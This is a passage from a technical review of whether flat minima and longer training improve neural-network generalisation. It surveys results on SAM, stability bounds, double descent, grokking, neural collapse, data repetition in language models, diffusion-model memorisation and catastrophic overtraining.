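The models' confidence on the training images may explain much of the pattern in the table. Cross-entropy curvature includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0001 at 99.99% confidence and about 0.0099, or 99 times as large, at 99%. A modest fall in confidence would therefore be enough to produce the 84-fold rise in the relative-flatness score under augmentation.

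The test results are consistent with this explanation. Calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.186 without regularisation to 0.014 with augmentation and SAM. The unregularised network may therefore look flat because it is almost certain about every image it has memorised. These measures are still poor predictors of accuracy, but this possibility makes the result weak evidence that sharpness has any benefit.

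Extra sharpness is not enough to improve a network either. On CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the relative-flatness score (higher means sharper) from 32 to 137, while test accuracy fell from 53.0% to 52.1%.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that networks can become sharper by learning a difficult boundary correctly, as well as by memorising. The task was to classify 100 points lying on two circles, one inside the other. When the experimenters replaced some labels with random ones, the networks learned irregular boundaries, became much sharper and did worse on new points. When the experimenters kept the correct labels and moved the circles closer together, the networks also became sharper, but every one still classified all the test points correctly.

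### The effect of more training data

Most comparisons of flatness use a fixed training set. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of data, but measured the flatness of every network using the loss on the same small set. They moved the weights in 500 random directions, recorded the distance in each direction at which the loss rose above a threshold, and used these distances to estimate the volume of the basin.

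In the most extreme MNIST case, a network trained on 60 images scored 67.5% on the test set, while one trained on all 60,000 scored 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images, but the network trained only on them sat in the larger, flatter basin of the loss surface. The sharper solution scored about 30 points higher on the test set.

Each new training example adds another way for a change to the weights to raise the loss, so it makes sense that basins shrink as data is added. On MNIST, the largest distance a simple network's weights could move was proportional to the size of the training set raised to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data cut the distance by about a third.

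Adding wrong labels also led to small basins, and those networks generalised badly. A small basin therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned more from correct data or memorised errors.

The results also contain some of the best evidence that flatter minima generalise better. With the training set held fixed, smaller batches and SAM led to larger basins and better test accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues. This is the relevant comparison for "train longer", because extra epochs reuse the same data. Fan and colleagues think most sharp solutions on a given loss surface are poor, though the best may also be sharp. If so, seeking flatness is a sensible way to choose among the solutions that training can reach.

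The measured benefit was small, though. On the full MNIST dataset, SAM scored 97.8%, compared with 97.7% for the standard optimiser. The relation between flatness and generalisation also failed in one case even with fixed data, where longer training on modular arithmetic shrank the basins while test accuracy rose.

Their volume estimate has weaknesses too. It counts only points that can be reached in a straight line, and in high dimensions the longest of the 500 distances dominates the estimate. Fan and colleagues found the same ordering on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they used most simpler summaries of the distances, such as the average or the shortest, so the main result probably doesn't depend on this flaw.

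### Flat solutions that memorise

It is possible to prove whether the flattest solutions must generalise, at least for small networks. Wen and colleagues study a task in which each input has *d* values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian of the squared-error loss. Their experiments use 100 training examples with *d* = 30.

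| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | yes | yes |
| With biases | no | no |
| With simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, so it can set a threshold that the input must pass before the unit responds. That is enough to allow a network that memorises everything:

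1. Give each training example its own hidden unit, whose incoming weights are a copy of that example.
2. When an input matches the example exactly, the weighted sum is 30. If even one value differs, the sum is at most 28.
3. Set the bias to −29. The unit now outputs 1 for its own example and 0 for every other possible input.
4. Choose the unit's outgoing weight so that the network gives the correct answer for that example.

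The network is right on all 100 training examples but outputs zero on the other roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs, so it has learned nothing about the rule.

It can still be as flat as any perfect solution. When a network fits its data exactly, the trace is twice the average squared length of the gradient of its output. Suppose that an example activates one unit with output *h* and outgoing weight *v*. Since the correct answer is 1 or −1, the product *vh* has size 1, and the squared length is

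$$31v^2 + h^2 \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{31}\,|vh| = 2\sqrt{31} \approx 11.1$$

The 31 is the 30 input values plus the bias. Scaling up the incoming weights and bias while scaling down the outgoing weight makes the two sides equal. Wen and colleagues prove that no perfect solution can go below this limit on any example, even if several units are active.

A sensible network with four units, one for each combination of the first two values, reaches exactly the same limit. Its trace is about 22.3, the same as the memorising network's, so we cannot tell them apart by flatness.

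Without biases the construction fails, because a unit with no threshold generally responds to about half of all inputs and so cannot single out one example among many. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest solutions then learn the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*. Flatness is an advantage here, since an approach that treats the network as nearly linear needs a number at least proportional to *d*².

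Their experiments with biases show that seeking flatness can harm generalisation. SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

The third case uses simplified layer normalisation, which divides the hidden units' outputs by their combined size. Some solutions of minimal sharpness memorise the training data here too, but SAM found networks that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led training to these better solutions, and Wen and colleagues don't know what.

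### Counterexamples with simpler losses

Flat minima can generalise badly even when the loss surface is simple. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, study smooth convex losses, which have no separate basins. Their definition of flatness is very strict, requiring the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance *ρ* of the solution. They construct a problem in which one such solution has a large loss on new data, however many training examples there are, while a sharp solution generalises as well as possible.

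They also analyse a version of SAM that finds the true worst point within a distance *r* at each update. It does reach a flat minimum. But when *r* is larger than *ρ*, its loss on new data can be at least proportional to

$$\eta^2 (r-\rho)^2\, T$$

where *T* is the number of updates. The harm can therefore grow with longer training until the loss is as bad as a trivial guess. Ordinary SAM has a similar worst case, and it may end at a sharp minimum despite its name. Plain gradient descent and SGD generalise well on the same class of problems if the learning rate suits the loss.

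These examples use artificial losses, so they don't show how SAM will perform on photographs. But they rule out any general theorem that flatness is enough for good generalisation, even for the simplest kind of loss surface.

Logistic loss permits another kind of failure, which is closer to everyday training. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take *n* equally spaced inputs and give them any labels at all, including random ones. They construct a network that outputs +*γ* or −*γ* at each input, always with the correct sign. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

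$$(n^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

With 100 examples and the constant set to 1, this limit is 4.5 at *γ* = 10 and 0.0004 at *γ* = 20. A network that fits pure noise can become arbitrarily flat by making its predictions more confident. This is the reverse of the rescaling objection, in which rescaling can make a network that generalises well look sharp.

### Theorems in favour of flatness

Qiao and Wang also show that flatness helps where a network's predictions are uncertain. Confidence cannot hide the network's sensitivity there, so low curvature limits how sharply the function can bend and prevents it from fitting every noisy label.

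They use this to prove a bound on the network's extra loss compared with the true function, over the range of inputs between the uncertain regions. With *n* examples, the bound shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−2/5</sup>, which is close to the best possible rate. Ten times as much data cuts it by about 60%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. It assumes that the network's outputs stay bounded, that its weights don't grow too quickly with *n*, and that it fits the data in that range at least as well as the true function does.

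This also gives one reason why a high learning rate could improve both flatness and accuracy. A higher rate lowers the stability threshold of 2/*η*, which excludes functions that bend too much. Flatness is then part of the explanation for the higher accuracy. In Qiao and Wang's experiments, training at a rate of 0.8 or 1 gave flatter solutions and smoother functions than training at 0.01. But a rate that is too high can exclude the true function. The result also covers only networks with a single input and one hidden layer.

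*Flatness and Generalization*, a different 2026 paper from the one on convex losses, covers two-layer networks with activations such as ReLU and high-dimensional inputs. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the answer depends on only a few directions in the input space. To deal with rescaling, it compares the flattest version of each solution.

The paper identifies a class of bad solutions whose hidden units point away from the relevant directions. For ReLU networks, even the flattest version of such a solution has at least about √*n* times the lowest possible sharpness, where *n* is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rescaling therefore cannot make these bad solutions look as good as the best, although it can make a good solution look bad.

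The paper then proves a stronger result for answers that are sums of functions, each depending on a single direction. If the labels contain very little noise and the network can represent the true function almost exactly, every solution close to the lowest possible sharpness generalises. The permitted noise shrinks as the training set grows, a demanding condition for real data. In the paper's experiments, the flattest solution generalised in most of the cases the theory covers, but not for a ReLU network learning a function of a single direction.

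The paper responds that the earlier counterexamples depend on unusual, discrete data. This objection is reasonable against the artificial convex losses but weaker against Wen and colleagues. Their memorising network requires every training example to be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them all. The paper states that Gaussian inputs are unlikely to meet this condition when there are as many examples as dimensions.

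That appears to be a mistake. When there are no more Gaussian points than dimensions, every point is almost surely a corner of their convex hull. Three such points in space, for example, almost surely form a triangle. The memorising construction should therefore work on such data if the network has biases, so discrete inputs cannot be why the theorems disagree. They may disagree because of other assumptions, such as the requirement that the hidden units' outputs not be too similar.

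Even where the positive theorem holds, it applies only to solutions near the lowest possible sharpness. Longer training might only move a network from a sharp solution to a somewhat flatter one, and the theorem does not show that such a move improves performance on new data.

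## When longer training helps late and when it hurts

Some networks keep improving on new data long after they have fitted every training example. Others get worse, either because they start to memorise their examples or because longer training makes them harder to adapt to new tasks. The best-known theoretical argument for short training is a guarantee that weakens with more training updates, which doesn't show that either kind of harm occurs.

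### A guarantee that weakens with every update

Hardt and colleagues built their case for training faster on stability. A training procedure is stable if swapping one training example for another hardly changes the result. More exactly, it is *ε*-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets *S* and *S′* that differ in one example,

$$\sup_z \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(A(S);z) - f(A(S');z)\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

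where *A*(*S*) is the network that training produces from *S*, and *f* is its loss on an example *z*. The average difference between training and test loss is then at most *ε*. A network can do much better on its training examples than on new ones only if including an example in training greatly changes the loss on it, and stability limits that change.

To find *ε* for SGD with one example per update, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs that start from the same weights and use the same *n* examples in the same order, except for one example that differs in the second run.

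1. With probability 1 − 1/*n*, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and the learning rate is not too high, this update cannot move the two sets of weights further apart.
2. With probability 1/*n*, they use the example that differs. If no gradient is longer than *L*, the distance between the two sets of weights grows by at most 2*ηL*.
3. A given distance between the weights changes the loss by at most *L* times that distance. Adding up the *T* updates gives

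$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

With *L* = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 after one epoch and 2 after 100.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so an update can push the two runs apart even when both use the same example. Hardt and colleagues then need the learning rate at update *t* to be at most *c*/*t*, and the limit grows as

$$\frac{T^{\,\beta c/(\beta c+1)}}{n}$$

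where *β* is the highest curvature. If *βc* = 1, a hundred times as many updates raise the limit tenfold. A schedule with a long phase at a constant rate satisfies the condition only with a very large *c*, which brings the limit close to *T*/*n*. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, so such a limit is useless after one epoch.

Test loss can fall even when the limit rises. Test loss equals training loss plus the difference between them, and longer training lowers training loss. If training loss falls from 0.50 to 0.10 while the difference grows from 0.02 to 0.20, test loss still falls from 0.52 to 0.30. The actual difference can also stay far below the limit.

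Hardt and colleagues' own results for convex losses illustrate this. They choose a learning rate to suit the length of the run and average the weights over the whole run. The expected test loss is then at most the lowest possible training loss plus

$$\frac{DL}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{T}}$$

where *D* is at least the distance from the starting weights to a minimum. The second square root falls from 1.73 after one epoch to 1.45 after ten, and approaches 1.41. The guarantee for test loss therefore gets slightly better with longer training. Longer runs use lower learning rates, which keeps the sum of the rates, and so the stability limit, from growing much. For strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive level *γ*, the stability limit is 2*L*²/(*γn*) however long training lasts.

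They also trained pairs of real networks on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the two sets of weights grew more slowly than the number of updates, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so they describe their limits as pessimistic. The distance closely tracked the difference between training and test performance, and halving the learning rate roughly halved that difference. Stability therefore seems relevant to how well real networks generalise, though the formulas greatly exaggerate the harm from extra updates.

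Hardt and colleagues left open whether networks that take a long time to train must generalise worse. They could not prove any reasonable stability for full-batch training on non-convex losses, but Geiping and colleagues later matched SGD's accuracy using full-batch training. Hardt and colleagues also left open the effect of momentum, which is the subject of *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026).

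### Test error that rises and then falls again

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues showed in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that a rise in test error can be temporary. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. How test error changed during training depended on the size of the network.

| Network | Test error as training continues |
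|---|---|
| Too small to fit the training set | falls throughout |
| Just large enough to fit it | falls, then rises |
| Large | falls, rises, then falls again |

The last pattern is called epoch-wise double descent. Early stopping is right for the medium-sized network, but stopping the large one once test error has clearly begun to rise may leave that error near its highest.

Their explanation uses effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

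$$\text{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\text{training error on } n \text{ examples}] \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Longer training raises this number. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that test error peaks when the number is close to the actual size of the training set. At that point, very few settings of the weights fit all the examples, and fitting the wrong labels distorts the network's other predictions. With more training or a larger network, many settings fit, and SGD can find one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on other predictions. This explanation is an intuition that theory supports only for linear models.

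The proposal is hard to use for deciding when to stop training. It sets *ε* to 0.1 by rule of thumb and leaves the width of the harmful range unspecified, so a rise in test error anywhere near the threshold would fit the proposal.

Wrong labels helped in Damian and colleagues' experiments, but those labels changed at every update, so the network could not memorise them. Nakkiran and colleagues kept the same wrong labels throughout training, so the network eventually fitted them.

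The epoch-wise results depend heavily on label noise. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied network size on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off near the threshold but did not peak. With 10% of labels wrong, test error rose after its first minimum, but further training could bring it below that minimum.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance, partly because standard practices such as early stopping should remove it. That argument mainly concerns double descent over network size. When double descent occurs over training time, stopping early avoids the rise in test error but also prevents the second fall.

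The second fall in test error may involve a kind of smoothing. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and measured how sensitive their fit to the training images was to changes in those images. In large enough networks, this sensitivity went through a double descent over the epochs, as test error did. Because this is sensitivity to the input rather than to the weights, it does not show that the minimum became flatter.

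### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a much longer delay. They trained a small transformer to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

Trained on half of the table, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before 100,000 updates and came close to 100% only near a million. The training half has 4,656 of the table's 9,312 entries, so at the usual batch size of 512, a million updates is about 110,000 epochs.

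They call this grokking, and think it may be distinct from double descent because validation accuracy never falls. But validation loss rises from about the 100th update to about the 100,000th before it falls, so stopping based on validation loss would have kept a network that had learned almost nothing about the rule.

The delay depends on how much data the network has. Power and colleagues also trained networks on a table showing the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training data covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make training take about six times as long. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rise almost together. Grokking appears mainly when there are barely enough examples to learn the rule, and extra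 updates then partly make up for the missing data.

Networks that memorise their training examples don't always generalise later. For the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorised its examples but did not generalise within the allowed number of updates, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table.

Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most other changes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the size of the weights. As the weights grow, training loss typically falls and then stays low, while test loss falls and then rises. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training set at once but generalises only after the weights have shrunk to the right size. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from tasks like those of Power and colleagues.

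Weight decay slowly shrinking the weights cannot fully explain late gains, because Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for the million-update run. A margin that keeps growing after training error reaches zero could also produce a late gain, even without weight decay.

Grokking also occurs without a neural network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples. Ordinary linear regression has no separate basins, so a long delay before generalisation is not evidence that training has been moving the weights towards a wide minimum.

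Power and colleagues found a link between flatness and generalisation. They trained networks from different starting weights on the table of rearrangements, stopped them after the same number of updates, when about half had generalised, and computed Keskar and colleagues' sharpness score. Sharpness and validation accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.795. Differences in learning rate cannot explain the correlation, since the runs shared a schedule. But the networks that had generalised computed a different function from those that had only memorised, so learning the rule could have caused the flatness. Fan and colleagues found the reverse on modular arithmetic with their own measure.

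### Flatness or neural collapse

Grokking separates fitting the training set from generalising, so it can show which other changes accompany each. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used it to compare two proposed causes of generalisation, relative flatness and neural collapse. Relative flatness is Petzka and colleagues' measure, in which lower scores mean flatter minima. In neural collapse, the network's internal features for all images of one class gather at a single point, and the points for different classes spread evenly apart.

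They measured collapse by comparing the spread within classes with the distance between them:

$$\text{NCC} = \sum_{c \ne c'} \frac{V_c + V_{c'}}{2\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2}$$

where *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the average feature vector for class *c* and *V<sub>c</sub>* is the spread around it. A low value means strong collapse.

On modular arithmetic, collapse began while the network was still only memorising. The relative-flatness score stayed high through that phase and dropped sharply around when validation accuracy began to rise. Han and colleagues accept that timing cannot establish a cause, so they also intervened on each property.

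In the first experiment, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added term that rewarded high NCC prevented neural collapse but left validation accuracy and relative flatness about the same. Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, at least on this task.

They then trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (ImageNet-100) with a reward for sharpness. They kept the reward throughout some runs. When they removed it partway through others, at epoch 200 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 150 on ImageNet-100, validation accuracy rose.

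| Data | Accuracy, reward kept on | Best accuracy | Flatness score before removal | Flatness score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 60% | about 78% | 2,210 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 38% | about 43% | 22,213 | 313 |

The experiment shows that making a network sharper in this way can do harm, but not that flatness is necessary for generalisation. A network with a sharpness score above 2,000 still classified 60% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, when guessing would give 10%, so it had generalised to a large extent. In *A Function-Centric Perspective*, networks with scores in the thousands were more accurate than much flatter ones.

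The recovery is also hard to interpret because Han and colleagues applied standard regularisation after removing the reward, which could have raised accuracy by itself. To save computation, they replaced the last layer's relative flatness with an upper bound, the kind of substitute that Opazo later found unreliable as a training target.

Confidence may explain part of the link as well. Han and colleagues prove that neural collapse leads to relative flatness, with a limit of about

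$$\lambda^2 k^3 M^4 \exp\!\left(-\lambda M^2 \tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of classes, *M* is the distance of each class from the centre, and *λ* is the scale of the last layer's weights. With ten classes and *M* = 1, doubling *λ* from 10 to 20 lowers the limit from 1.5 to 0.00009. The features stay where they are and the network only becomes more certain.

Han and colleagues report that pushing networks towards sharpness delays generalisation, but pushing them towards flatness does not improve it much. They suggest that relative flatness may be more useful for diagnosis than as a target for training. They do not know how closely the delays they created resemble ordinary grokking.

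### How many times to repeat a text

Language model developers have a reason to train for more epochs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites figures showing that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, so text becomes the scarcer resource.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to nine billion weights, to measure how well repeated data substitutes for new data. They trained one model with 8.7 billion weights on 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's final validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

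They fitted a formula for the number of new tokens that would be worth as much as a repeated set:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 15$$

where *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. The table applies it to one billion tokens.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1.0 billion |
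| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 44 | 44 billion | 15.1 billion |
| 100 | 100 billion | 16.0 billion |

Training for four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text, but the gains fade quickly after about 16 epochs. By this formula, repeating a dataset can never make it more useful than new text 16 times its size.

The loss predicted by the formula can only level off as training continues, but in models trained for 44 epochs, the actual loss began to rise partway through and ended well above the prediction. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularisation could prevent this rise, so they left it out of the formula.

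The best number of epochs also depends on the size of the data set and the compute available. With only 100 million tokens, the lowest loss came from training with roughly 20 to 60 times as many epochs and weights as the standard single-pass recipe. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computation.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites work on better regularisation for models that reuse scarce text, and a theoretical argument, based on linear regression, that larger data sets can bear more repetition. If better regularisation delays the rise in loss, the 16-epoch figure describes one training recipe and is not a fixed property of text. Ren and colleagues found that repeating examples during fine-tuning can even produce better results on mathematics and science tests than using new ones.

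### When diffusion models begin to memorise

Diffusion models show most clearly why a lower training loss can be harmful. They learn to remove random noise from images, and they generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. Their loss averages over all noisy versions of every training image, so it has only one ideal solution, and a model that reached it would generate only copies of its training images. A classifier, by contrast, can fit its training set in many ways, because its loss depends only on its answers for the training examples.

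Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long models take to approach that solution. They trained a network with four million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 updates, regardless of how many photographs were in the training set. Memorisation began later, after about 300 updates per photograph.

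| Training images | Good new images from | Memorisation from |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100,000 updates | about 150,000 updates |
| 2,048 | 100,000 updates | about 610,000 updates |
| 8,192 | 100,000 updates | about 2.5 million updates |

Between the two times, the model produces good, new images. More data widens this window, and under the rule there is no window with fewer than about 330 photographs. Longer training is harmless until the second time and increasingly harmful after it.

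Bonnaire and colleagues ruled out repetition as the reason larger training sets delay memorisation. Repetition was the obvious explanation because, at a batch size of 512, memorisation begins after 300 updates per photograph, when training has used each one about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the set. They tested this with full-batch training, in which every update uses every photograph once. After a given number of updates, all the models had used each photograph equally often, but those with more photographs still memorised later.

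They attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal solution. Part of it is smooth and would be nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and networks learn smooth functions first. The rest is fine detail specific to the training images, which takes much longer to learn. In a simplified model that they solved exactly, the two parts correspond to two separate groups of eigenvalues, and the smaller a part's eigenvalues, the longer it takes to learn.

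Both times shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width, and switching to Adam also shortens them. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot store the fine detail and does not memorise, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues tested networks of only 1 to 16 million weights, so the figure of 300 updates per image should not be applied to commercial image generators.

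### Longer pre-training and worse fine-tuning

Longer pre-training can also improve a language model yet leave it worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pre-training. They fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task.

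Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always helped. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall results fell to the level of a version with half as much pre-training. When the models were instead fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving their performance on that task but led to greater losses on some general tests.

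A seven-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had not trained for long enough relative to its size. The smaller model began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight, while the larger one had processed only about 430 per weight. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

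The saved versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later versions had both more pre-training and a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity on ordinary web text.

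Extra pre-training therefore lowers the model's perplexity before noise is added, but increases the damage the noise does. As pre-training continues, perplexity after the noise first falls and then rises, and the rise starts sooner when the noise is stronger. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, with the rise starting sooner at higher learning rates.

Retuning the fine-tuning learning rate for each model helped only in some cases. Across six fine-tuning tasks, very long pre-training still eventually worsened performance on the new task in two and on general web text in four. A lower learning rate protects the model's earlier abilities, but it can also keep the model from changing enough to learn the new task well. Whether very long pre-training does harm depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning learning rate falls as pre-training gets longer.

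Springer and colleagues reproduce the effect in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength *σ* lowers the loss by *σ*². It also gives the noise another way to do damage, which adds 2*dγ*²*σ*, where *d* is the number of inputs and *γ* is the size of the noise. The feature is worth learning only if

$$\sigma > 2d\gamma^2$$

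The table uses made-up features of strength 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, with 2*dγ*² = 0.4. It leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Features learned | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.29 | 0 | 5.29 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.80 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The last feature makes the original model perfect but the disturbed one worse. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from the old one. A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights delays the harm but lowers performance on the new task.

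These findings conflict with the claim that longer training flattens minima. The rise in loss under random noise is average-case sharpness, and it grew with every increase in pre-training. The models also got better at predicting new text as they got sharper, so the link from flatness to generalisation fails here too, until fine-tuning begins. (A change in the size of the weights could account for some of the increase.)

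Liu, Xie and colleagues found the opposite when they continued pre-training on artificial text. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because those models had reached the lowest possible loss, and models trained on web text rarely do. This would mean that a model sharpens while it still has features to learn and flattens only afterwards. The progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues observed fits the first stage, but seeing a model sharpen and then flatten in one run would be much stronger evidence.

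Learning-rate decay may be partly responsible, since the 2026 experiments by Yano, Rofin and their colleagues linked it to greater sharpness and worse results after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues' controlled runs do not rule this out. All of them ended at a rate of zero, but the cosine schedule stretches with the length of the run, so a model trained on 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many tokens at low rates as one trained on 4 billion. Measuring sensitivity during a long run at a constant rate would show how much of the damage comes from the extra training itself.
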